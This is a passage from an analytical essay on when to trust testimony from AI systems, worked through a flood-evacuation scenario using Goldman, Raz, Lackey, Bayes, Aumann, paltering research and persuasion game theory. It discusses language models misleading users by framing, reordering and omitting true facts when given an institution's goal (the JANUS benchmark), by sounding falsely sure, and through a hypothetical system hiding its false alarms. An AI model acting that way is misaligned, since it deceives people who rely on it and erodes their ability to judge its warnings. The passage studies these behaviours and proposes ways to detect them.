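The conclusion is too strong if it means that an unsupported output is no evidence at all. People reasonably dress by a thermometer's readings, though it can't take responsibility for them. Sparrow and Flenady are more convincing about what a listener loses. A frightened official might say afterwards that they were following the system's advice to evacuate, and if nobody is responsible for the system, the inquiry has nobody else to question. The town could have a duty hydrologist issue every warning under their own name. With five minutes, the hydrologist could not vouch for tonight's calculation, but could take responsibility for having tested the system and for deciding to rely on it.

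AI systems still invite trust. According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), people in ordinary conversation treat them as informants by default, arguing with chatbots and citing them in discussions, and the design encourages this with first-person language, apologies and corrections. The paper allows that researchers and others with a settled policy may treat every output as raw data to verify. It also relies partly on readers checking their own habits, which is weak evidence about the general public, though the design features are easy to see. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) likewise ties assertion to inviting the audience to believe something, but this leaves open whether the audience should believe it without further evidence.

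*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes a more cautious way of talking. It would model AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers to study questions such as when to defer to them, and words that apply only to people would be kept inside the model. The official could then ask the same questions about the flood system as about a human forecaster, without assuming that the system can keep a promise.

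*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes replacing the speaker's responsibility with a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Where health, liberty or public deliberation is at stake, an AI system without such a certificate could neither assert nor deny a claim and would have to return "Undetermined". In the flood case, applying this rule strictly could leave the official without a useful answer when it is needed most. But the rule restricts flat assertions, so the system could still give a probability of flooding. During the dry season, an auditor could also have checked whether the system's probabilities were accurate. That check would be essential because, as the paper warns, uncertainty figures alone do not distinguish a warranted claim from a fluent one.

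### Choosing whom to believe

Suppose that the system recommends evacuation and the county engineer, on the telephone, advises waiting. Goldman's article is about just such a layperson, caught between two experts and unable to become an expert before deciding, whether for lack of time, money or ability. He lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
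- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth a layperson cannot assess. The official can still learn something from how the exchange goes. If the engineer rebuts every point the system makes and the system never rebuts one of the engineer's, that is some sign that the engineer knows more. Goldman is wary of treating quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. Such replies are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which writes fluently even on subjects it handles badly. In five minutes the official could probably do little more than put the engineer's best objection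 to the system and see whether it has an answer.

Credentials are quick to use if someone has looked them up beforehand. The engineer's are a licence and work experience, and the system's might include a validation report from the national weather service. Interests are often even easier to find out. Goldman cites research showing that, among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. In the town, the developer's contract may penalise missed floods but not false alarms, which is a reason to expect too many warnings. The engineer may have certified the embankment, which would be a reason to expect reluctance to call it unsafe.

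Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. But if a layperson can't judge answers to hydrological questions, how can they tell whether past answers were right? He answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. Few people could work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Similarly, people who couldn't have predicted a flood can see whether River Street is under water.

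A record of the system's past warnings could therefore fit on one line, and it is probably the most useful thing the official could have. It has to cover both the nights when the system gave a warning and the nights when it didn't. It also has to give the total number of warnings, because two false alarms in three warnings is a worse record than two in thirty. Serious floods are rare, so even a complete record may be short, and if the developer replaced the forecasting model last month, most of the record describes a different system.

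### Setting one's own reasons aside

Linda Zagzebski thinks that once the official has decided that the system forecasts floods better than they do, they should no longer consult their own view of the river. Adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, she holds that an authority's testimony gives a *preemptive* reason, which replaces the listener's other reasons instead of being added to them. For example, someone who stops at a red light because the law requires it may still be in a hurry, but they don't weigh that against the law.

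Raz argues for this from error rates. If I am wrong more often than the authority, and I give its opinion extra weight but sometimes overrule it, I make mistakes at its rate when I follow it and at my own, higher rate when I overrule it. I can match the authority only by always deferring. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one flashes the rest of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. Humans bet on green about 75% of the time, so they are right on only about 62.5% of trials if the lights follow no pattern (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

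Lackey thinks experts should be advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else. Her most telling objection is that if an authority's word replaces all my other reasons on a subject, I can't recognize an outrageous claim as wrong. Suppose a pastor whom I regard as a moral authority tells me that women are morally inferior to men. I would have no reasons left for thinking he is wrong. Zagzebski answers a similar worry with the case of a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. The patient can conclude that this physician is no authority. Lackey replies that the patient can only conclude this by comparing the prescription with what they already know about pills, which is the weighing that preemption was supposed to rule out. The same difficulty arises when two authorities disagree, as the system and the engineer do.

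Lackey also denies that Raz's argument supports preemption. Someone could follow an authority every time because its word always outweighs their own reasons, without discarding those reasons. They could do even better by following it except where it is very probably wrong.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) finds preemption especially troubling when the listener and the authority already agree, because the listener would have to replace good reasons with the mere fact that the authority shares the belief. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises the problem of experts who prey on the people who defer to them. *Expertise and Authority* (2019), by contrast, defends a version of the authority view that is meant to escape Lackey's criticisms.

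Raz mentions in passing that his argument assumes "there is no other relevant information available", and this condition is decisive in the flood case. If the official overrules the system because the rain doesn't look so bad from the window, the argument applies, and they will probably do worse than by deferring. But the warden saw seepage at noon, and the system has no data on seepage, so ignoring the warden would mean throwing away relevant evidence.

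An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's cases, Matilda, a cancer specialist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is the word of a competent colleague who had no time to go through the test results with her. The diagnosis is right, and Matilda arguably knows that it is, but Lackey thinks she should not assert it flatly as his doctor, because she could not answer any questions about it. An official whose control-room screen shows only a forecast is in the same position when the nursing home calls to ask why.

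### Taking someone's word about what is right

Advice to evacuate combines a forecast with a judgment about how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that evacuating does the same harm whether or not the flood comes, and that it fully protects the people who leave. At a 40% chance of flooding, evacuating is worth doing only if leaving everyone in place during a flood would be more than 2.5 times as bad as moving them (1 ÷ 0.4). The system's record may show that its 40% is accurate, but how bad it is to move a frail person out of bed at night, compared with the alternatives, is partly a moral question that can't be settled by observing whether a flood comes.

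Many philosophers find it odd to settle moral questions on another person's word. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys possible explanations. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Relying on others may damage one's character. Or people may have reason to seek *moral understanding*, a grasp of why something is right or wrong, and to use it in their judgements. An official who evacuates because the system recommended it may do the right thing without being able to say why it is right.

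The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses the term "pessimists" for people who find reliance on moral testimony problematic. Optimists see nothing wrong with it if other testimony is acceptable. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but argues that this makes it less than ideal rather than bad, and that nobody would understand more by ignoring a reliable source. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, gives a reason for deferring. People who suspect that they are biased can't correct for it by thinking harder, because the bias may affect that thinking too. An official whose mother lives in the nursing home might have good reason to ask someone else.

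*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* suggests an alternative to either deferring to a speaker or ignoring them. A speaker can work with listeners to help them grasp the reasons, and this kind of testimony can give them understanding. It need not take long in the flood case. The system could report a 40% chance of a flood and add that evacuation makes sense if a flood with residents still in place would be at least two and a half times as bad as moving them. The official would rely on the system for the chance of a flood but do the moral weighing themselves. This seems better than a bare "evacuate", even for an optimist, because the official knows the residents and will have to explain the decision to their families.

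### How much a warning should change the estimate

A warning is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should move a listener. To keep the sums simple, replace the system that gives percentages with one that either warns or stays silent. On nights like this, the embankment fails 30% of the time. The system warns before 90% of failures, but also on 20% of the nights when the embankment holds. The chance of failure after a warning is

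(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 66%.

Out of a hundred such nights, the embankment fails on thirty, and the system warns on twenty-seven of those. The embankment holds on the other seventy, and the system warns on fourteen of them. So twenty-seven of the forty-one warnings are right. The fifty-nine nights without a warning include three failures, so when the system gives no warning, the chance of failure falls from 30% to about 5%.

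An official who has heard that the system catches 90% of failures might easily take a warning to mean a 90% chance of failure. That confuses the share of failures that trigger a warning with the share of warnings that are followed by a failure. The difference grows as failures become rarer. On a calmer night, when the chance of failure starts at 3%, the same warning would raise it only to about 12%.

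The two rates also have to hold for nights like this one. If the official's 30% already accounts for a week of rain, and the system warns mainly because of the same rain, the warning should raise that 30% by less than the calculation does.

Goldman uses the same rule to work out what a second expert adds. The odds of failure start at 3 to 7. A warning is 4.5 times as likely before a failure as otherwise (0.9 ÷ 0.2), so it raises the odds to 27 to 14, or a 66% chance. If a second system has the same rates and makes its errors independently, its warning multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, and the chance rises to about 90%. If the second system only copies the first, its warning was certain to follow, so the chance stays at 66%. Goldman's own example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are and even if each is as reliable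 as he is.

A second system that repeats only 80% of the first one's warnings also adds no evidence if it is as likely to repeat a false warning as a true one. It adds evidence only if it is more likely to repeat the true ones, for example because it uses a different gauge or checks for errors that the first system misses. Two forecasting models trained on the same rainfall archive may share many mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between one model and a person standing on the embankment.

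This also lets us calculate how far off preemption can leave an estimate. Suppose the original system reports a 40% chance of flooding, and such reports have been accurate. The odds are 2 to 3. The warden then telephones about the seepage. If seepage is three times as likely before a flood as on other nights with the same forecast, the odds become 2 to 1, and the chance is about 67%. An official who had let the system's report replace every other reason would still put the chance at 40%.

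### Agreeing without sharing the evidence

The official can also reply with their own estimate. If they think the chance is 20% and the system reports 40%, each can treat the other's figure as evidence, revise, and announce a new one. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that such a disagreement cannot persist under certain conditions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states the theorem for two people who reason by Bayes' rule and share a correct *prior*, the probabilities they start from before either sees any private evidence. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal.

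A stated probability can convey evidence even when the speaker gives no reasons. In one example, a district will flood if, and only if, the river peaks above three metres and the embankment is leaking. Each has a 50% chance, independently of the other. The system knows that the river will peak above three metres, and the official knows that the embankment is leaking. Each announces a 50% chance of flooding. The system can then infer that there is a leak, since otherwise the official would have announced 0%. The official can make the matching inference about the river, so both raise their estimates to 100%.

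Aumann's theorem puts no limit on how long reaching agreement takes, but Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that it need not take long. Two honest, rational people with a common prior can, with high probability, agree within ε about a quantity between 0 and 1 by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. Agreement to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred bits, times a constant, and halving the gap takes four times as many. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* puts the number of messages on the order of 1/(ε²δ), where δ is the chance that the exchange fails to produce agreement. Neither figure depends on how much the two people know, so a system with a week's worth of analysis needs no more messages than one with a single gauge reading.

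However, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that two people can agree on an estimate far from the one they would reach by pooling their information. Suppose that a district floods only if exactly one of two sluice gates is open, and that each gate is equally likely to be open or shut. The system can see one gate and the official can see the other. Whatever each of them sees, the chance of flooding is 50%, so both announce 50% and learn nothing from each other's estimate, however often they repeat it. If either said "My gate is open", the other would know whether the district will flood. The same work proves that people who nearly agree are also close to the pooled estimate if their sets of information are *substitutes*, meaning roughly that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. The gate observations are the opposite, because each is useless without the other.

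Agreement also doesn't always last. In the case of the river and the leak, both parties began at 50%, and their agreement disappeared as soon as they announced it. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs problems that two well-chosen bits of communication would solve. On these problems, people who exchange only their current conclusions need a number of steps proportional to the number of things each might have observed to reach lasting agreement. Reporting the observation can take exponentially fewer bits than exchanging conclusions.

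In the town, exchanging enough messages would be easier than meeting the theorem's assumptions. A system that inflates its estimate from 40% to 70% will move a trusting official just as real evidence would, and the theorem does not protect against this. The official may also start with different beliefs about the embankment, and then the two could keep disagreeing without either being irrational. To learn anything from the system's estimate, the official also needs to know roughly what would have led it to give a different one. The leak was easy to infer because there were only two possibilities, but few people could infer the evidence behind a large forecasting model's output.

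### What people hear in a confident answer

Stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate. A system is well *calibrated* if the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Calibration alone is not enough. If the embankment fails on 30% of nights, a system that reported 30% every night would be perfectly calibrated but useless. It also needs what researchers call *discrimination*, which means giving higher figures on the nights when the embankment fails.

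Even if a system has both, its listeners may not. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence that 301 people in the United States placed in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

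To measure discrimination, the researchers took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had received more confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%. Participants also considerably overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The explanations therefore gave readers very little of the models' useful information about which answers to doubt.

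In another experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of their explanations. The long explanations were typically between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest version gave no reasons, only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement, but longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

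The wording also had a strong effect. "I am sure" produced the most trust, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of the models' actual confidence, so the extra trust was unfounded. A system whose developers reward it for obedience could exploit this by always sounding sure.

The same effect is useful if the words are accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers selected these responses from existing data rather than running a new trial, but the result suggests that a model can convey some of its uncertainty in a few words.

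All three models are far behind those of 2026, and they were right only 50% to 63% of the time on questions the researchers chose to range from easy to hard. Newer models would leave fewer errors for people to miss. The effect of length is less likely to disappear with better models, because it comes from the readers. A paragraph of hydrology that the flood official can't assess may make the forecast more convincing without helping them judge it. A system that has only a few sentences would do better to give its estimate, how often such estimates have been right, and perhaps one reason the official can check.

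Better-matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across those experiments, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could learn when to doubt the model but did not know enough to choose a better answer. An official who learns that tonight's forecast is unreliable is in a similar position, unless there is still time to call the engineer or send someone to look at the embankment.

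## Choosing which true reasons to give

After stating its estimate and its record, the flood system may have time for one or two of its forty reasons. It can mislead the official here without saying anything false. For example, the upstream gauge stopped reporting at noon. In the evening, the system could truthfully say that the gauge has shown no rise since noon, but the official would probably take this to mean that the water upstream is steady.

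### Paltering

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this *paltering*, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In a lie by omission, the speaker only leaves a mistake uncorrected, while someone who palters says something misleading. In one of their examples, a used car has failed to start twice in the past year. When a buyer asks if it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

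To find out how well this works, the researchers had 80 students each play a landowner facing a coached buyer. The buyer planned a commercial development, which made the land much more valuable. When the students asked about this, some buyers admitted it, some lied, and some paltered by saying, truthfully, that they had only ever developed residential property. The palter was nearly as effective as the lie. Among students who heard the truth, 92% believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% after the palter and 3% after the lie. The lowest price students would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie.

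The students then learned what the buyer had really planned. They rated the truthful buyers' honesty at 6.0 out of 7, the palterers' at 3.0 and the liars' at 2.3, though the gap between palterers and liars could be due to chance. People who palter judge it less harshly. In an imaginary car sale, participants in the seller's role rated their own palter as more ethical than participants in the buyer's role did (3.4 against 2.5 out of 7). In an online negotiation, researchers told 51 buyers to answer honestly, and 10 of them paltered anyway. A developer who checks an AI system's messages only for false statements applies the palterer's standard and would approve the remark about the gauge.

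The same article reports that 52% of 184 executives said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. This figure needs more caution than the experiments. One author, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of data fraud in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, three of her four co-authors say that she helped collect the data for the executive survey but not for any of the other studies, and the fourth does not know.

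### What silence tells a sceptical listener

A listener who knows what the speaker wants them to believe can learn something from what the speaker leaves out. In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately analysed disclosure games, in which a speaker can hide information but cannot falsify it. Suppose the firm that owns the embankment has an inspection certificate with a score from 1 (crumbling) to 10 (sound), with each score equally likely. The firm wants the official to think the score is high, and it can either show the certificate or say nothing.

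If the official took silence to mean an average score of 5.5, every firm with a 6 or more would show its certificate. Silence would then come only from firms with scores of 1 to 5, which average 3, so firms with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show theirs too. That leaves scores of 1 to 3, which average 2, so a firm with a 3 would also show its certificate. Eventually only a firm with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing its certificate, and the official can take silence to mean a score of 1. Economists call this *unravelling*. Frechette (2017), a presentation on communication experiments, contrasts this kind of disclosure with cheap talk, where nobody can verify the messages. In the special cases it lists, disclosure conveys all the information and cheap talk conveys none.

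Unravelling depends on the official knowing that the firm has a certificate and has had the chance to show it. With a five-minute deadline, the official can't be sure of the second condition. Suppose that half the time, whatever the score, the firm cannot get the certificate to the official before the deadline. Firms with scores of 5 or more still show it when they can, but firms with scores of 1 to 4 do better to stay silent and let the official suppose that they ran out of time. Of twenty equally likely cases (ten scores, with and without enough time), fourteen end in silence, and the average score among them is 65 ÷ 14, or about 4.6. Silence still lowers the official's estimate slightly from 5.5, but the official can no longer infer from it that the embankment is crumbling.

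Every night the flood system leaves out thirty-eight of its forty considerations, whether or not they favour evacuation, so an official who took each omission as bad news could never believe a warning. It is better for the official to ask a direct question. Saying when the upstream gauge last reported takes a few seconds, so lack of time would not be a good explanation for failing to answer. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier negotiation experiment involving a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who did not ask directly never heard about the fault. They also found that participants judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question. However, the official can ask about the gauge only if they think of it.

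### Raising the bar

A listener can also consider the speaker's motive when deciding how much evidence to demand. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, imagine an election with ten voters. Someone who knows how all ten will vote mentions three who support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you would assume that the three are typical and that A will probably win. If the speaker is trying to convince you that A will win, the same three names are weak evidence, because the speaker would have picked A's supporters anyway. Glazer and Rubinstein work out which facts should persuade such a listener when time, or how much the listener can take in, limits how many facts the speaker can present.

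In one simple case, a job applicant has worked for two previous employers, and the new employer has time to hear from only one of them. Each job has a performance score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and the two scores independent. The new employer wants to hire the applicant if the scores add up to at least 1. The applicant knows both scores and wants the job whatever they are, but can prove only one.

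Suppose the employer hires anyone who shows a score of at least *t*, where *t* is 1/2 or more. Applicants will show their higher score, and the employer can make two kinds of mistake:

- hiring someone who has one score of at least *t* but a total below 1
- rejecting someone whose scores are both below *t* but add up to at least 1

If we draw all possible applicants as points in a square, with one score along each side, areas in the square are probabilities. The wrongly hired applicants fill two triangles whose short sides have length 1 − *t*, with a combined area of (1 − *t*)². The wrongly rejected ones fill a single triangle with short sides of length 2*t* − 1 and an area of (2*t* − 1)²/2. The chance of a mistake is therefore

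(1 − *t*)² + (2*t* − 1)²/2.

The error is lowest at *t* = 2/3, where the slope of the expression, 6*t* − 4, is zero. The employer is then wrong 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6 of the time. If the employer raises the bar above 2/3, the extra applicants who miss it include more good ones than bad ones. A bar of 1/2 might seem natural because the two scores have to average at least 1/2, but the employer would then be wrong a quarter of the time, always by making a bad hire.

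If the employer always checked the first job instead of letting the applicant choose, the error would be at least 1/4. A self-interested applicant's choice is therefore informative if the employer requires a higher score, because an applicant who can show the better of two scores but cannot show 2/3 reveals that both are below 2/3.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) prove in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* that no rule can bring the probability of a mistake below 1/6, even if the employer decides at random which job to check. Consider three applicants with scores of (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). Only the first deserves the job, but whichever score the first one shows, one of the other two can match it. The employer must therefore either reject the first applicant or hire at least one of the others. If the rule involves chance, the three probabilities of a mistake still add up to at least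 1. The proof divides part of the square into trios like this one, with no applicant in more than one trio, and the unavoidable mistakes add up to a sixth of the square.

The result changes if the speaker wants the employer to decide correctly. Suppose that a referee knows both scores and can report only one. The referee can give the higher score when the total is at least 1 and the lower score when it is not. The reported score will then be at least 1/2 exactly when the applicant deserves the job, so an employer with a bar of 1/2 never makes a mistake. This extension of the example gives the following error rates:

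| Employer's bar | Speaker wants the job | Speaker wants the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 0% |
| 2/3 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Trusting a self-interested speaker hurts the employer more than doubting a helpful one. An employer who doesn't know which kind of speaker this is does better with the higher of these two bars if there is more than a 40% chance that the speaker is self-interested. For the same reason, the official should demand a more striking fact from a system whose developers rewarded it for evacuations than from one they rewarded for accurate summaries. The value of 2/3 will not carry over to the official's decision, because it assumes uniform, independent scores and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Leaving people in the path of a flood may be much worse than moving them unnecessarily.

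When there are more facts, the listener can make fewer mistakes by specifying which combinations count. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, there are five independent facts, each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener should agree if at least three do, but the speaker has time to show only two. A listener who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those where exactly two facts support the speaker. If the listener numbers the facts in advance and accepts only two neighbouring ones, such as the second and third, the number of wrong cases falls to 5, because three supporting facts nearly always include a neighbouring pair, while two usually aren't neighbours.

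A town could use this idea by deciding in the dry season which facts a warning has to include, perhaps an upstream gauge reading and the rainfall forecast for the same valley. The system could then no longer choose its two most alarming facts from forty. The official also has to follow the rule when the warning comes. In the two-job case, Glazer and Rubinstein show that a listener who has promised nothing can still have good reason to follow the best rule, given how the speaker responds to it. But the speaker has to know the rule, so announcing it beforehand is safer.

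### The same facts in a different light

A speaker who has to include certain facts can still choose how to present them. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests whether language models do this when they have an institution's goal to promote. It uses 160 scenarios, 20 in each of eight areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario has a person with a decision to make and six facts, three in favour of what the institution wants and three against. Every model wrote two summaries from the same facts in the same shuffled order. The instructions for one asked for a concise summary to support the decision. The instructions for the other gave the model a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join an insurance plan, but did not tell it to mislead anyone.

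The researchers compared the two summaries on five measures, which apply just as well to a flood warning:

- *selection*: which facts the summary includes
- *emphasis*: how much of the text each side gets
- *ordering*: which facts come first
- *specificity*: whether the numbers survive, or "40%" turns into "a real possibility"
- *framing*: how the wording colours a fact, as in "only 40%" or "as high as 40%"

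Across 12 model configurations, the goal made little difference to which facts appeared. The summaries included 98.5% of unfavourable facts, down from 99.6%, and 98.9% of favourable ones, down from 99.3%. The models rarely dropped numbers either. But all 12 configurations moved favourable facts forward, and the shift was statistically significant in 11. On average, it was about equivalent to swapping the order of one in ten pairs of a favourable and an unfavourable fact. Framing changed more, and the change was significant in all 12 configurations. On a scale from −1 (wording that works against the goal) to 1 (wording that works for it), framing rose by an average of 0.2. Seven configurations also gave favourable facts a significantly larger share of the text.

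In the insurance scenario, the summary described the yearly limit of $8,900 on the family's costs as "just $8,900". The plan covers care outside its network only in listed emergencies, and the summary presented this as an "emergency safety net". It also said that the restriction keeps premiums low, which was not one of the six facts. The summary included all six facts, so a checker that looked only for missing facts would have found nothing wrong.

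To test whether people noticed the distortion, Giannouris and colleagues showed two annotators 50 pairs of summaries along with all the facts, without revealing which summary was goal-driven. In the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, 56% of the annotators' judgements picked the goal-driven summary as giving too favourable an impression, compared with 14% in the 25 lowest-scoring pairs. The scores therefore measure something readers recognise, though even in the highest-scoring pairs the annotators often did not find the goal-driven summary more misleading. Another language model had judged the framing, and its judgements matched a manual check on 79 of 100 examples.

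The distortion was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero in law for most models. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably better. The two versions of GPT-5.4 shifted least on average, but GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may behave differently. Telling two small models not to introduce framing bias or soften any fact reduced the framing shift by nearly two-thirds in each.

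These summaries had room for all six facts, so JANUS does not show what the models would have left out if they could fit in only two of forty. The models had little to gain by omitting anything, which may partly explain the small effect on selection. Ordering could also matter more under time pressure than the benchmark suggests, because an official who stops reading after two lines never reaches the facts that the system moved down. JANUS also keeps the evidence fixed, so it does not test how accurate models are when they choose their own facts to persuade with.

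*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models, gives the selective use of facts as an example of a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. The trouble is fairly easy to see in the insurance summary, because the choice of facts serves the insurer's goal and hurts the family. It is harder to see when the speaker leaves something out for the listener's benefit.

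### Leaving out a fact because it would mislead

Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view. She thinks he would be mistaken to do so, and therefore doesn't mention them. Everything she says is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that she has nevertheless manipulated Bob, and names five conditions that together define *rational manipulation*:

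- The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of a conclusion.
- The speaker believes that the conclusion is true and rationally justified.
- The speaker knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
- The speaker deliberately leaves the fact out, for fear that it will mislead the listener.
- The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

Breakey gives three reasons for thinking it wrong, all based on autonomy. The first is consent. People who argue for a conclusion usually present themselves as frank and well informed, which makes them more convincing. Bob takes part in the discussion on that understanding, and he would presumably want to hear any evidence he considers relevant. Anna's method works only if he doesn't know about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", which is much like the disclosure test for manipulation in general.

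The second reason is respect for Bob as a thinker. Anna has decided that he would reason badly and has replaced his reasoning with her own without telling him. This also leaves him with a fragile belief. If he comes across the missing facts next week, he won't know why Anna thought them misleading, and he may stop trusting her. She also gives him no chance to show her that she has misread them. The third reason is Bob's right to make up his own mind. Even if Anna is the better reasoner, that doesn't entitle her to decide what he believes or to shape the choices he makes as a result.

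One might reply that true beliefs matter more than how people come by them. Breakey discusses an argument about climate science by the philosopher Stephen John, who concludes that experts should sometimes keep ordinary scientific practices, such as excluding some data sets, out of view. John thinks that laypeople have a naive picture of how science works, so learning about these practices makes them wrongly doubt sound results. Breakey answers that this treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that scientists could instead find out what worries people and address it. This answer is convincing when there is time for that conversation, but it is less clear what a scientist should do with thirty seconds on the radio, when mentioning the excluded data would raise a doubt and explaining why the exclusion is harmless would take ten minutes.

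Breakey makes an exception for lack of time. A speaker who covers the points that seem most telling and runs out of time for the others is not manipulating anyone, although burying a fact in the small print to keep it from the listener is still manipulative. The exception no longer applies once the speaker has talked to the same person long enough or often enough to have had time to mention the fact. Other exceptions concern what the listener expects. Jurors know that the rules of evidence exclude some facts, and people know that a salesperson will make the case for buying. A speaker also need not mention a fact the listener already knows. Teachers can leave out material that would confuse young children, whose autonomy calls for less deference and who will later be able to judge that choice for themselves.

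In the flood case, suppose the system's last two warnings were false alarms, both caused by a faulty gauge that the town has since replaced. The official is new and hasn't heard about them. The system has good grounds to recommend evacuation, and to expect that the official would give the false alarms too much weight if told about them. It mentions the 40% chance and the river's rapid rise, but leaves out the false alarms.

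If it left them out because the other two facts were more telling and the five minutes were up, this is not rational manipulation. If it left them out because the official might otherwise refuse to evacuate, all five conditions hold. Lack of time is a weak excuse here, because it takes about five seconds to say that the last two warnings were false alarms and that the town has replaced the gauge responsible. The excuse is better for a fact that is quick to state but slow to put in context, such as an odd result in one of the thousands of simulations.

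Breakey allows that good consequences might justify rational manipulation in "especially rare, urgent, and high stakes circumstances". The flood is urgent and lives are at stake, but the circumstances are less clearly rare, because the system's reason for hiding its false alarms tonight will apply before every flood, in every town that uses it. If officials found out, they might discount the next warning. The exception also depends on the speaker being right about what the listener should conclude, which here involves a moral judgement that is the official's to make. The false-alarm record is also a material fact, so a duty to disclose such facts would apply whatever the system's motive.

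Officials could agree in advance to some omissions. Breakey accepts that jurors mainly want to reach the right verdict and would consent to limits that help them do so. A flood official is in much the same position. In the dry season, the town might decide that warnings should leave out errors from equipment it has since replaced. The system could then omit the two false alarms without manipulating anyone, because the official would know the rule and could ask for the full record at any time.

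Without such an agreement, it matters why the system left out the false alarms, and it may be unclear what counts as a language model's reason. Jones and Bergen note that many definitions of deception depend on beliefs and intentions, which are hard to attribute to these models. They call it *strategic deception* when a system can give true output but gives deceptive output if its instructions or rewards favour doing so. The town could look for a similar pattern in omissions by adapting the paired instructions in JANUS. The town would give the system the same forty considerations each time, with room for only two, first asking for a useful summary and then telling it to get the district evacuated. If the false alarms appear in the first set of summaries but not the second, lack of time cannot explain the omission, since both sets had the same room.

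## Cues, emotion and urgency in place of reasons

The system can also influence the official without adding any facts about the river. It could put the county engineer's name at the top of the warning, mention that every other town on the river has evacuated, show a photograph of the 1998 flood, call tonight "another 1998", or start a countdown. The official can absorb any of these in a couple of seconds. They are all *cues*, features of a message or its setting that people use to judge a claim without examining the case for it.

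### Two routes to a changed mind

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people change their minds by two routes. People on the *central route* think through the arguments, while those on the *peripheral route* rely on cues such as the speaker's status. People take the central route only if they are both motivated and able to think about the matter. Shelly Chaiken made a similar division in the same period, but described the quick route as a set of learned rules, such as "experts are usually right" and "if most people agree, it is probably true". She also proposed that people can use these rules and examine the arguments at the same time.

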